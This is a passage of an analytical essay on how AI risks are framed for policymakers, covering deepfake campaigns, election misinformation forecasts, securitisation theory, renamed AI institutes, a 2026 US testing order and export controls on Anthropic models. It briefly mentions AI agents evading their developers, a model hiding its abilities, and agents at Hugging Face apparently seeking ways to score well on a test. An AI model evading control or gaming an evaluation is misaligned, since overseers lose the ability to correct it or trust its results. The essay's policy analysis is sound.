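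It has grown almost entirely by covering more kinds of content and more services that deliver it. That could help with some misuse, for instance if a chatbot gave a terrorist illegal instructions. But Ofcom's job is to regulate what online services expose their users to, and a model can escape its developers' control before it has any users. Parliament would need to pass a different law to make companies prove they can switch off an unreleased model.

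## What happened when deepfakes and election misinformation were the entry point?

In early 2024, campaigners against deepfakes asked for a legal duty on companies that build AI models to prevent misuse of those models, which most child-safety laws don't include. Some of these campaigners mainly feared a catastrophe from AI, and hoped that a law on fake images would establish that developers are accountable for what their models enable. Legislators later passed several laws on deepfakes, but nearly all of them omitted that duty.

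### The letter and its signers

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, was the lead author of the open letter *Disrupting the Deepfake Supply Chain*, published on 21 February 2024. The signers wanted governments to fully criminalise deepfake child pornography, even when the child is fictional, and to punish anyone who knowingly creates or helps spread harmful deepfakes. They also wanted software developers and distributors to prevent their products from making harmful deepfakes, and to be liable if their safeguards were too easy to get around.

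The open letter on deepfakes had more than 300 signers at its launch (PR Newswire, *More than 300 international experts release open letter*, 2024). Two days later it had more than 850 (Bloomberg Government, *Artificial Intelligence Stakeholders Call to Outlaw Deepfakes*, 2024), and it eventually reached 1,655. The signers included Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who has long warned about losing control of AI; Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to fight bias in AI; and Steven Pinker, a psychologist who has dismissed fears of an AI takeover. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, and researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind also signed (Silicon UK, *Open Letter Urges AI Deepfake Regulation*).

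The letter begins with a reminder that many experts think AI could do significant harm to humanity. The reasons it then gives are about pornography, fraud, elections, public confusion and performers' livelihoods, not extinction. A note adds that signers may have had other reasons but doesn't list any. According to PR Newswire, the organisations that helped prepare or promote the letter included the Center for AI Safety, the Future of Life Institute and ControlAI, all of which worry about catastrophic risk. The website that hosts the letter discloses that Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, funds it, and The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026) lists Tallinn among the AI safety movement's most influential donors. The letter doesn't mention these connections, though a signer who looked could have found them in a few minutes.

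### Liability along the chain

ControlAI ran its own campaign against deepfakes from December 2023 to June 2024. ControlAI's *Campaign against Deepfakes* reports that 64 British legislators endorsed the group's policy, and that the group led a coalition of organisations "chiefly outside the AI risk sphere". Future of Life Institute's *Combatting Deepfakes* names some members, including the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the National Organization for Women and the children's charity Plan International.

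Miotti and Wasil (2024), in *Combatting deepfakes*, worked out ControlAI's proposal in detail. They describe a supply chain that starts with a few companies and ends with billions of people who could make a deepfake. Punishing only the people at the end would not work, they argue, because there are too many of them and they are hard to identify. They would therefore put duties on everyone in the chain:

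- Anyone who made or spread a deepfake would commit a crime, and victims could sue.
- Model developers would have to show that they had taken reasonable steps to stop their models from producing sexual or fraudulent deepfakes, that users could not easily undo those steps, and that the training data contained no illegal material.
- Model providers, which offer models to users, and compute providers, which rent out the computing power, would have to watch for misuse and cut off the people responsible, much as banks check their customers for money laundering.

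One of Miotti and Wasil's examples is a call that thousands of voters received before the New Hampshire primary in January 2024, in which a fake Joe Biden urged them not to vote. American regulators fined the political consultant behind the call $6 million, and a phone company that carried it paid $1 million. A jury acquitted the consultant of criminal charges. Nobody penalised the company whose software had cloned the voice. Under Miotti and Wasil's proposal, a court could have asked whether that company had done enough to check what its customers were doing.

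They also predict that malicious users would have access to deepfake technology only through online services, which can cut them off. That is too optimistic, since they themselves say that nobody can withdraw software once people have downloaded it. The law might discourage developers from releasing new models for download, but it would do little about the tools already on people's computers.

### Why it appealed to people who feared extinction

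In January 2024, Connor Leahy, who then ran the AI safety company Conjecture and now directs ControlAI's work in the United States, explained the strategy openly in TIME's *To Stop AI Killing Us All, First Regulate Deepfakes*. Leahy called deepfakes a specific case of a far more general problem that society would have to deal with well to have any hope with artificial general intelligence, or AGI (AI that matches people at most tasks). Leahy proposed starting with deepfakes because banning them was "a very politically popular position". ControlAI's *Disrupting The Deepfake Supply Chain* (2024) cites a poll in which 86% of people in Britain supported a ban and 5% opposed one.

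The deepfake proposal is attractive because its rules could also help control catastrophic risks. If a court can hold a developer responsible for a fake video that a stranger made, it is a smaller step to do the same for a virus that a stranger designed. Requiring providers to be able to cut off users would also discourage companies from releasing powerful models that nobody can recall. And once compute providers have to know who their customers are, a government can more easily enforce a limit on the computing power used to train a model. Leahy wanted such a limit, through an international agreement, and told TIME that this and the deepfake proposal were both only first steps.

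When the interviewer asked how anyone could trace an image to the system that made it, Leahy replied that the law would not have to catch every case, because the risk of punishment would change developers' decisions. This is a reasonable answer for deepfakes, since they are numerous and society survives them, but it works less well for a catastrophe that happens once. Deepfakes and catastrophic risks may also require different precautions. A filter that stops a model from undressing people in photographs does nothing to stop an agent from evading its developers, so the precedent would be more useful to Leahy than the precautions.

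Leahy's interview is clearly an entry point, since anyone who read it would have known what came next. Miotti and Wasil are less direct. They present deepfakes as a threat to rights and national security, and near the end they say AI will need a wide range of other policies, citing two of their own earlier papers. Readers learn only from the reference list that one paper is about extinction risk and the other about a global cap on computing power.

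### ControlAI drops the entry point

ControlAI launched *The Direct Institutional Plan* in March 2025. Under the plan, the group tells lawmakers plainly that superintelligence, meaning AI more capable than all of humanity combined, could cause extinction, and asks them to prohibit its development. Gabriel Alfour, who devised the plan, explained the change in *The spectre haunting the AI safety community* (February 2026). The deepfake campaign was one of several short campaigns that ControlAI ran partly to get funding. Once it had raised money to concentrate on superintelligence, it first tried traditional methods of influencing policy, but the results were unclear, and it could not tell how much it had contributed to them. Experts had warned that politicians would not listen to talk of extinction and should hear about "current issues" instead. Alfour thinks they were wrong, because most lawmakers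 had never heard the argument and needed little persuading once they had.

ControlAI's own figures give this some support. Its deepfakes campaign won the backing of 64 legislators in about seven months, or nine a month. Its extinction campaign won 112 in about 15 months, or between seven and eight a month. Extinction, supposedly unmentionable, therefore won support nearly as fast as the more popular subject of deepfakes. The comparison is rough because ControlAI doesn't report how much work each campaign took. The extinction statement also asks only for "binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems", while the earlier deepfakes policy would have made particular companies liable.

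The deepfake campaign also seems to have given ControlAI few useful contacts. García Martínez (2026), in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, writes that ControlAI had no insider contacts in Parliament when it began these briefings in late 2024 and had to start from scratch. That is odd for a group that had signed up 64 legislators a few months earlier. Some people, such as the former defence secretary Lord Browne, did support both campaigns. But if the account is right, winning support on deepfakes did little to help ControlAI win support on extinction risk.

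One critic who replied to Alfour counted only 35 members of the House of Commons among the 112, and looked up five of them. The critic could find only one who had said anything about superintelligence, while others had talked about deepfakes, data centres or subjects unrelated to AI. Signing a statement is a small commitment, and these findings are a fair reason to doubt that ControlAI has made extinction a priority for many politicians, but they don't show that leading with deepfakes would have worked better.

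Another critic, Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum where Alfour's essay appeared, called the deepfake campaign misleading. He thought it had exaggerated the harm with cherry-picked statistics, and suspected that its organisers mainly wanted to slow down AI. Alfour denied that it was misleading and pointed out that most people find non-consensual pornography abhorrent, whatever they think about extinction. An organiser can sincerely want both to stop deepfakes and to slow down AI, so it is hard for outsiders to tell which was the main motive.

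The statistics are easier to check, and the campaigners handled some of them carelessly. According to the open letter, sexual deepfakes grew by 400% between 2022 and 2023, and deepfakes of all kinds grew by 550% between 2019 and 2023. The press release for the same letter puts the growth in deepfakes of all kinds between 2019 and 2023 at 400%. *Deepfake Liability* (Gordon-Tapiero, Kaplan and Parchomovsky, 2026) reports a 464% rise in pornographic deepfakes since 2019. All of these figures show rapid growth, so the mistake doesn't undermine the case for a law, but a sceptic who noticed it would reasonably question the other numbers.

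ControlAI has given up popular topics but still uses popular formats. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that it pays video creators to warn about extinction, under titles such as "This 17-Second Trick Could Stop AI From Killing You". One of these videos had 1.6 million views, and an episode ControlAI sponsored on Hank Green's science channel had 1.8 million. Green told the newspaper that he leaned towards thinking it silly that AI would kill us, so creators don't necessarily believe the warnings they are paid to promote.

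### The election chaos that didn't come

Elections were one of the campaign's main reasons for urgency. About half the world's population lived in countries that would vote in 2024, and ControlAI warned in January that deepfakes were a growing threat to democracy. Miotti and Wasil expected deepfake election fraud to increase, probably until the American vote in November. In April the Future of Life Institute promoted an opinion article by one of its staff titled "Humanity is one convincing deepfake away from a global catastrophe".

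Researchers who counted the fakes afterwards found far fewer than these warnings suggested. The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, identified 16 pieces of viral AI-generated disinformation or deepfakes in the British general election, and 11 in the French and European elections combined. It found no evidence that they had changed a result. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, reviewed all 78 cases in *Wired* magazine's database of AI use in elections. They found no intent to deceive in 39 of them, and concluded that people could have produced most of the deceptive content cheaply without AI. Meta reported that AI content made up less than 1% of the election, political and social misinformation that its fact-checkers rated during that year's major elections.

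These counts mostly miss private messages and phone calls, they leave out fakes that nobody detected, and Meta has an interest in a low figure. Warnings may also have helped, because journalists and election officials were ready. Sam Gregory of WITNESS, a human rights group that works with video, had urged such preparation for years under the slogan "Prepare, Don't Panic". In testimony to Congress, Gregory (2023) criticised "counter-productive hype" while insisting that the time to act had come. That advice has held up better than the Future of Life Institute's headline. Preparation may have reduced the harm, but it can't easily explain why people made so few deceptive fakes.

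Some foreign influence campaigns did use AI, though mainly for writing. Since 2024, OpenAI has reported banning accounts linked to Russia and Iran that had used ChatGPT to write articles and social media comments in several languages. Most of this material seemed to attract little attention.

A chatbot can also mislead voters without anyone intending it, for instance by giving the wrong date or place to vote. Someone who goes to the wrong polling station can lose their vote, as can someone who believes a fake recording. Campaigners who focused on malicious users said little about this problem.

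### What does a missed forecast cost?

A legislator who heard in 2024 that deepfakes would upend elections may be less inclined to believe the same people about extinction. Suppose the legislator thinks a group is equally likely to be careful, in which case 70% of its warnings come true, or alarmist, in which case 20% do. If one warning fails, the chance that the group is careful falls from 50% to 27%:

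0.5 × 0.3 / (0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.8) ≈ 0.27

If its next warning comes true, the chance rises again to about 57%. The campaigners' warning about sexual deepfakes did come true, as the Grok scandal later showed. But that forecast deserves less credit than the calculation implies, since such images were already spreading in 2024 and even an alarmist could have predicted more of them.

The miss could also cast doubt on the reasoning behind the longer-term forecast, not just on the people who make it. A contributor to an online forum raised this in *Where are all the deepfakes*. Many arguments about catastrophe assume that once enough people can use a dangerous technology, somebody will use it to do great harm. Plenty of people could make political deepfakes and had reasons to, yet few did so with much success, so the assumption may be wrong.

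One reply was that society already had defences against fake images, because people had lived with doctored photographs for decades, but has far weaker ones against a new disease. This is a good answer, because a fake video has to reach and fool many people to swing an election, whereas a single release of a pathogen might be enough to start an epidemic. Another reply was that bad actors might be saving their best fakes for a pivotal moment. That is possible, but 2024 had many pivotal moments, and the same excuse could be made for almost any failed prediction.

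How much the failed prediction should count therefore depends on what the advocate claimed. Leahy presented deepfakes and AGI as instances of the same problem, so evidence that society copes fairly well with political deepfakes should slightly reduce the fear of AGI. An advocate who had claimed only that one liability law would help with both would have less to retract. Either way, the failed prediction provides little evidence about loss of control, which can happen without anyone misusing a model.

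### What became law

When the open letter appeared, the United States had no federal law aimed at deepfakes. Fifteen months later, on 19 May 2025, President Trump signed the Take It Down Act. The act makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, including images made with AI. Since May 2026, it has also required online platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar sponsored it in the Senate, teenage victims campaigned for it, and the House passed it 409 to 2. Some civil liberties groups feared that platforms would delete lawful material to be safe.

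The Act partly meets the letter's demand for criminal penalties, but not its demand that developers build safeguards into their products. It is hard to tell how much the letter contributed to the Act, since fake pornographic images of Taylor Swift had caused an outcry a month before the letter appeared.

More than half of American states have passed laws on deepfakes in elections, and courts have struck down some of them. California passed two in 2024, one letting people sue over deceptive election content and the other making large platforms block or label it. Christopher Kohls, who had made a parody advertisement with a cloned voice of Kamala Harris, challenged both. In August 2025 a federal judge struck down the first for violating the right to free speech, and the second because federal law protects platforms from liability for what their users post. The social media company X sued to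 block a similar law in Minnesota. Scientific American called the lawsuit "deeply troubling" in an article urging Congress to give everyone a right to their own voice and likeness.

Miotti and Wasil expected free-speech objections, and answered that copyright and defamation law already limit speech while making exceptions for parody. That answer may be enough for fake pornography and fraud. Such exceptions are much harder to write for politics, where courts protect speech most strongly and exaggeration is normal. A law regulating developers would have the same problem, because a model that blocks imitations of a politician will also block a lot of legitimate satire.

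The table compares ControlAI's demands with the main American and British measures.

| Link in the chain | What ControlAI wanted | What legislators did |
|---|---|---|
| People who make or share deepfakes | Criminal penalties, lawsuits by victims | Take It Down Act; British offences for making and sharing intimate deepfakes |
| Social media platforms | Duties to remove illegal content | Removal within 48 hours in the US; Online Safety Act in Britain |
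| Model providers | Monitoring users and cutting off abusers | Online Safety Act extended to chatbots; British plans to ban "nudification" tools |
| Model developers | Proof of effective safeguards and clean training data | No general duty |
| Compute providers | Monitoring customers | No comparable duty |

Ofcom's *Deepfake Defences* notes that several developers have voluntarily signed up to watermarking schemes, which embed a hidden signal in an image so that software can recognise it as AI-generated. Miotti and Wasil were right to call this inadequate. A determined user can remove a watermark, and a woman whose classmates share a pornographic deepfake of her is not much better off if everyone knows it is fake.

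### Grok

Most of the campaigners had moved on before the strongest evidence for their focus on developers appeared. In late December 2025, users of X began asking Grok, the chatbot built by X's parent company xAI, to undress women and girls in photographs, and Grok posted the results publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit, examined a sample and estimated that Grok had produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including roughly 23,000 that appeared to show children.

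Criminal penalties for individual users could not have kept up with that, but the company could have. In January it restricted the feature to paying subscribers, and then it blocked edits that put real people in revealing clothing. It made these changes within weeks, which suggests it could have made them before release, as a duty to take reasonable precautions would have required.

Governments mostly responded with existing laws. Ofcom and the European Commission both opened investigations into X under laws written for online platforms. These laws could apply to Grok because the same company ran the chatbot and the social network. They would have been much harder to apply to a developer that only released a model for others to download. The British government also brought into force an offence of creating intimate deepfakes, and the US Senate passed a bill to let victims sue the people who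 make or share them.

Britain has come closest to regulating development itself, and it did so for the narrowest harm on ControlAI's list. Before the scandal, ministers had proposed to criminalise AI tools designed to produce images of child sexual abuse. They had also proposed letting approved organisations test whether models could make such images, which testers could not do without legal risk because creating one was a crime. This gives outsiders a way to examine a model before its release, but it doesn't require developers to submit to the tests.

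The scandal may still have helped ControlAI's open campaign. García Martínez writes that deepfakes had been a marginal issue in 2023, and that the spread of sexualised images led some parliamentarians to question whether existing law was adequate and to try to understand AI better. By then ControlAI had stopped asking them to ban deepfakes and could raise superintelligence at the first meeting.

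## How does the frame decide which institution acts, and how?

Ofcom investigated the Grok scandal under a law written for online platforms. If the first reports had been about Grok helping someone hack into a power station, intelligence officials would probably have led the response, with different experts and powers. In both cases, the complaint could have been that a company had released a model without adequate safeguards.

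A frame can affect what a government does as well as how many people want it to act. When advocates describe a problem, they identify a victim and someone to blame, which makes the problem the responsibility of a particular committee or agency. Its officials then use the powers they already have, since getting new ones usually takes a new law.

### Who is to blame, and who takes charge?

In *Causal Stories and the Formation of Policy Agendas*, an article in Political Science Quarterly (1989), the political scientist Deborah Stone argued that people start to treat a misfortune as a political problem when they come to see it as something humans caused and could change. Stone divided explanations into four kinds, according to whether anyone acted on purpose and whether anyone wanted the result:

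- An accidental cause involves neither, as when a storm floods a town.
- An intentional cause involves both. Maricopa Community Colleges' *Developing Causal Stories* gives the example of companies that chose higher profits over controlling their pollution.
- An inadvertent cause is a deliberate act with a result that nobody wanted, often through carelessness.
- A mechanical cause is a machine, or a person following orders, that carries out somebody else's will.

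The break-in at Hugging Face could fit several of these. If it was an accident, OpenAI can fix the fault. If OpenAI ran the test carelessly, the matter falls to a safety regulator or a court. The cause might also be mechanical, since the agents seem to have been looking for information about how to score well, and then companies would need to change how they train and test models. A prosecutor would be most likely to act if somebody had meant the agents to attack.

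People usually attribute loss of control to carelessness, because no developer wants it to happen. Under the national security frame, the concern is instead that a foreign government, a terrorist or a criminal will deliberately use a model to do harm. Stopping them is the job of intelligence agencies, the military and the police. But this frame also shifts blame away from the company that built the model.

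Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones, also political scientists, studied how issues move between institutions, which they call venues. They argue that an issue's public image and its venue affect each other. *The Politics of Disequilibrium* (Baumgartner and Jones, 1991) describes how Americans in 1955 expected nuclear power to be "too cheap to meter", but two decades later were convinced it was dangerous. While nuclear power looked like cheap energy, its supporters could keep decisions among a few friendly officials. Once it looked dangerous, critics could take it to courts and other regulators, whose hearings produced more bad news.

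Tobacco is an even clearer case of a new frame opening a new venue. Smokers had long struggled to win damages because juries thought smoking was their own choice. In the 1990s Mississippi's attorney general sued the companies for what the state had spent on treating sick smokers, which made the victim the taxpayer, who had not chosen to smoke. Other states copied this approach, and Baumgartner and Jones credit such legal theories with most of the action that led to a national settlement costing the industry hundreds of billions of dollars.

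A third theory, securitisation, explains how leaders justify going beyond normal politics. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde argued in 1998 that an issue becomes a security issue when someone presents it as a threat to survival and the audience accepts this as a reason for extraordinary measures. This definition applies whether or not the threat is real. An advocate who warns bluntly of human extinction is therefore also trying to securitise AI, but extinction threatens everybody, while a national security threat is to a particular nation and usually comes from an enemy.

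Governments that agree AI is a threat still assign it to different institutions. Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, mapped which terms appeared close together in official AI policy texts from 2023 to 2025. In European texts, the most influential terms for putting policy into practice concerned certification, such as "conformity assessment". In American texts they were sectors such as education, employment and finance, and in Chinese texts they concerned generated content and its labelling. Word patterns are only indirect evidence of what officials do, and the American texts included President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. By mid-2026 the American government was treating the most capable models mainly as a security matter, so a country's approach can evidently change.

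### One worry in four frames

The table shows one worry, that companies are building and releasing unsafe frontier models, under four frames. The first three rows reflect the laws and proposals on jobs, children and deepfakes, and the last reflects what the United States did in 2026.

| Frame | Who gets the blame | Likely institution | Likely instrument | People protected | Gap left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
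| Jobs | Employers, AI companies | Labour departments, tax authorities | Layoff reports, retraining, income support | Workers | Whether the model is safe |
| Children | Chatbot companies | Consumer regulators, state attorneys general | Age checks, content rules, lawsuits | Minors and their parents | Misuse by adults, agents that evade control |
| Misinformation | People who make fakes, platforms | Media and election regulators, police | Removal orders, labels, criminal penalties | Voters, people shown in fakes | Duties on developers, dangers other than content |
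| National security | Foreign governments, terrorists, hackers | Intelligence agencies, export-control officials | Classified tests, limits on access | Government networks, infrastructure, the public indirectly | Accidents inside companies, public scrutiny |

Good drafting can overcome these tendencies. A legislator can put independent testing into a child-safety bill or a duty on developers into a deepfake bill. But somebody has to fight for those additions. If nobody does, officials will tend to produce what the table lists.

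### New names in London and Washington

The British government set up the AI Safety Institute in 2023 to test frontier models. On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, renamed it the AI Security Institute in a speech at the Munich Security Conference. According to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the institute would concentrate on chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. A new team would study criminal misuse with the Home Office. The institute would also work with the defence ministry's science laboratory, which the AI Now Institute, in its *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* (2025), interpreted as a turn towards military uses of AI.

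Kyle also said that the institute's work "won't change", and for people who feared catastrophe this was largely true. Its chair, Ian Hogarth, said that it had focused on security from the start. In a letter to a parliamentary committee ten days later, Kyle (2025) warned that risks might come "from the models themselves" and not only from people misusing them. The press release contained no such warning, but the institute kept working on the problem and in July 2025 launched a £15 million fund for research on making AI systems behave as intended. People mainly concerned about discrimination did worse, because the institute, the government's best-known AI tester, would not work on bias. Kyle assured the committee that other parts of the department were doing so.

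The American change went further. On 3 June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, announced that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. In the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he told it to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", and to look for hidden dangers in adversaries' AI systems. It would also guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments and help ensure that the United States dominated international standards.

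In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, written for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, MacKenzie said the institute's core mission had survived with support from both parties. Carvao (2025) saw a turn away from long-term risk and public accountability towards speed and competition. Both are partly right. The testers kept their jobs, but they now worked for a body that also had to argue abroad against regulating the companies they tested. The word "demonstrable" was awkward for anyone worried about loss of control, because in 2025 the case for that risk rested heavily on forecasts. Incidents such as the one at Hugging Face have made that less of an obstacle.

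Germany has since chosen the word "security" for its own institute, according to LawAI, a think tank on law and AI. German proposals have favoured a narrow technical role for the institute, tied to national security, though officials have hinted at a broader one.

Leicht doubted that a new label would be enough. In Leicht's example, Paul, head of AI security, warns Congress about loss of control, and people soon notice how much he resembles Saul, who was head of AI safety. Paul then has to explain the difference, and the answer "cannot be 'security sounds great to Republicans'". One reader suggested that safety is about the harm we might do to others, and security about the harm others might do to us. The distinction is useful, but loss of control fits neither half very well, because a country's own companies could inflict it on that country.

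### An order about hacking

In April 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced that its new model Mythos was exceptionally good at hacking. The announcement did more than any advocate's message to bring frontier models under national security officials. The White House prepared an executive order, but Trump refused to sign it hours before the signing planned for 21 May. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), by the Washington lobbying firm BGR, says that David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, had reportedly raised concerns. *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing* (binarybreakaway, 2026) quotes Trump as not wanting to do anything to "get in the way of that lead", meaning America's lead in AI.

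Trump signed a revised order on 2 June. A commentator quoted in *Trump signs executive order for AI testing* compared it with a leaked draft and found one major change, a cut in the government's review period from 90 days to 30. According to the text in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the process has three steps:

1. Officials develop a classified test of how well AI models can carry out cyber operations.
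2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects secret government networks, uses it to decide which models count as "covered frontier models".
3. Developers of those models can volunteer to give the government access for up to 30 days before they release them to other trusted partners.

The Treasury, the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security lead this work. They only have to consult the Commerce Department's standards agency, which houses CAISI. A year earlier, Lutnick had called CAISI the industry's primary point of contact in government. But once officials saw the problem as hacking, the NSA was the obvious agency to handle it.

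Framing the order around hackers also leaves predictable gaps. A model that could help someone make a pathogen, or that hid its abilities from its developers, would qualify for review only if it was also good at hacking. The most capable models tend to be good at many things, so such a model may well qualify anyway, but the testers would still be looking for hacking risks rather than these other dangers. Like other tests before release, the review could also miss models that companies already use internally.

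The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes an apparent shift from safety, meaning giving AI systems human values, to security against outside threats. But it also describes a presidential memorandum, signed three days after the order, that requires AI systems adopted by national security agencies to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". Commanders have their own reasons to want AI that follows orders, and research done for them could help with loss of control more generally. The requirement covers only systems that those agencies use.

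The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but people who wanted mandatory rules could still see some value in it. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* argues that a government test for dangerous models is the foundation a mandatory system would need. Just Security, a law and policy journal, points out that the administration could not lawfully have required licences without a statute, and the order did not invoke one.

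### How an export rule took a chatbot offline

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used its statutory power over exports to restrict two of Anthropic's models. Export controls require companies to get a licence before they send sensitive goods or technology abroad, or in some cases share them with foreigners at home. The United States had used them to keep advanced AI chips out of China. On 12 June Lutnick signed a letter applying them to Mythos 5 and its public version, Fable 5, which had come out days before. The Associated Press' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) called this the government's most significant step yet to restrict access to the most advanced models.

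Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that the department probably relied on a 2018 law that lets it privately "inform" a company that it needs a licence. Officials had often used this power to stop particular sales of chip technology to China. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that this time they made Anthropic get a licence before giving access to any foreign person anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees. According to Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026), Lutnick had stretched laws about transferring technology to cover merely using it.

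Anthropic said the government was worried about jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards, and that the weaknesses were minor and common to other models. A jailbreak is as useful to an American criminal as to a foreign spy, but export law distinguishes people by nationality, so the letter did too. Under its terms, an American fraudster could keep using Fable, while a Canadian engineer at Anthropic who might have fixed the problem could not. In practice, Anthropic shut off both models for everyone because it could not verify users' nationality in real time, Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman reported for Reuters.

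In late June the department let Anthropic release Mythos to selected partners. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. Fox Business reported in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026) that it was unclear what changes or assurances had persuaded officials. Outsiders therefore couldn't tell whether there had been a serious danger or, if so, whether Anthropic had removed it.

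On 26 June OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and it waited until July for approval of a broad launch. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that no company will treat a request as voluntary after seeing what happened to Anthropic. The Center is on the left and hostile to Trump, but *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank much friendlier to the technology industry, reached the same conclusion. The administration reportedly finished its "voluntary framework" in August without publishing it. In October, Conner wrote in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) that it was still unclear which models the framework covered.

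### What did the security frame gain?

The main gain was speed. The government withdrew Mythos about two months after learning about it, while the GUARD Act, meant to protect children from chatbots, was still waiting for a Senate vote eight months after its introduction. Part of that speed came from consulting fewer people. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls, told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to. Reviewers might have asked whether access to a chatbot should depend on nationality.

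The frame also brought in experts with knowledge that few civilians have. Someone testing whether a model can break into a power grid has to know how real grids fail, and a government can't safely publish that. This justifies keeping the test questions secret, but is a much weaker reason for hiding how the testing process works. A driving examiner can keep the route secret and still tell everyone what they have to do to pass. The commentator in *Trump signs executive order for AI testing* called the classification of the process "egregious" because company employees without security clearances could not find out how the government would judge their work.

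The order's support on the right is harder to credit to messaging. The same commentator, who opposed the order, called it a fairly major win for the safety-minded people in an administration that had promised to leave AI alone. That is impressive, considering how little other arguments for regulation had moved Trump. But the officials were responding to a model that could hack. The episode shows that a demonstrated danger can move them, but we can't tell from it whether they would respond to an advocate who merely described loss of control in security terms.

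### What did it cost?

Secrecy made it impossible to rule out bad motives. Anthropic had been fighting the administration over military uses of its models, and in February the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk. A commentator in Transformer suspected that the withdrawal was meant to punish Anthropic and that the model had not seriously frightened officials. Nobody has shown this, and the Center for American Progress accepts that the action may have been legitimate. It worries more that such a system permits abuses like giving one political party early access to a powerful model before an election. Published criteria and a right of appeal would reduce that danger without revealing hacking secrets.

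Some of the confusion came from a lack of preparation. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, said the government lacked the experts it needed because officials had earlier dismissed the risks. The result, according to the remarks PYMNTS quotes, was an "opaque, almost vibes-based system". That problem might disappear as agencies hire people, though the next one probably won't.

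If China is the main danger, slowing down an American company can look like helping China. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that policymakers who treat AI leadership as a matter of national security create a nearly irresistible argument against regulation, because they turn debatable choices into questions of national survival. AI companies have used the same language in their submissions to the government. Trump's reason for refusing to sign the first version of the order was a clear example. An advocate who uses this frame to restrict a dangerous model therefore also strengthens the case for building the next one faster.

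Scientists who wanted to ban nuclear tests in the 1950s faced a similar problem. Another reader of Leicht's essay quoted a history of that debate, according to which scientists moved by moral concerns had to uphold nuclear deterrence to have any influence. They helped secure the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which moved tests underground, but both superpowers kept building weapons. In a 2025 essay, *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of AI Securitisation*, Leicht argued that AI's move into national security was not inevitable and that people should stop treating it as if it were.

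For someone who fears loss of control, the most serious drawback is the neglect of accidents. The order and the letter were both meant mainly to keep capable models away from hostile users. The letter's reported terms did not stop Anthropic's American staff from running Mythos internally, for example. Export controls are also of limited help in preventing misuse once a developer has published a model for download. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that they can still work, but only if officials apply them at the right chokepoints.

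### Does the public care which harm a rule addresses?

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, offer some evidence on whether voters would want different rules for different harms. In December 2025 they surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. They used a conjoint experiment, in which respondents repeatedly choose between two proposals whose features vary at random, to estimate how much each feature affects the choice. A proposal could aim to protect people from AI harms or to promote innovation. It could be written by governments or technology firms, and could apply nationally or internationally. Each person judged proposals about AI in the workplace, in policing and in warfare.

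The stated purpose mattered most. Respondents were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal if it aimed at safety, about four times the effect of either other feature. That figure understates the preference, because in about 43% of pairs both proposals had the same purpose and respondents could not choose between safety and innovation. In the other 57%, the safety proposal must have won about 61% of the time:

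(0.56 − 0.43 × 0.5) / 0.57 ≈ 0.61

People's preference for safety was about equally strong for AI in policing, warfare and the workplace, but the use affected whom they wanted in charge. They preferred governments to firms for policing and warfare, but had no clear preference for either in the workplace. They leaned towards international rules for all three uses, most strongly for warfare.

This suggests that advocates don't need the national security frame to make the public want safety, though it may help them argue that a government should provide it. The study can't settle the matter, because it did not include children or misinformation, and rules on military AI are different from rules that keep a chatbot away from foreign spies. Respondents also read about both benefits and risks before each set of choices, a balance that real campaigners don't offer.

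Respondents preferred international rules on warfare, but in 2026 the American government acted alone and locked out its allies' citizens along with everyone else's. American respondents may not have minded, since they had no clear preference between national and international rules overall. But people in Germany and Britain favoured international rules, and they were among the users who lost access.

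### Do first choices last?

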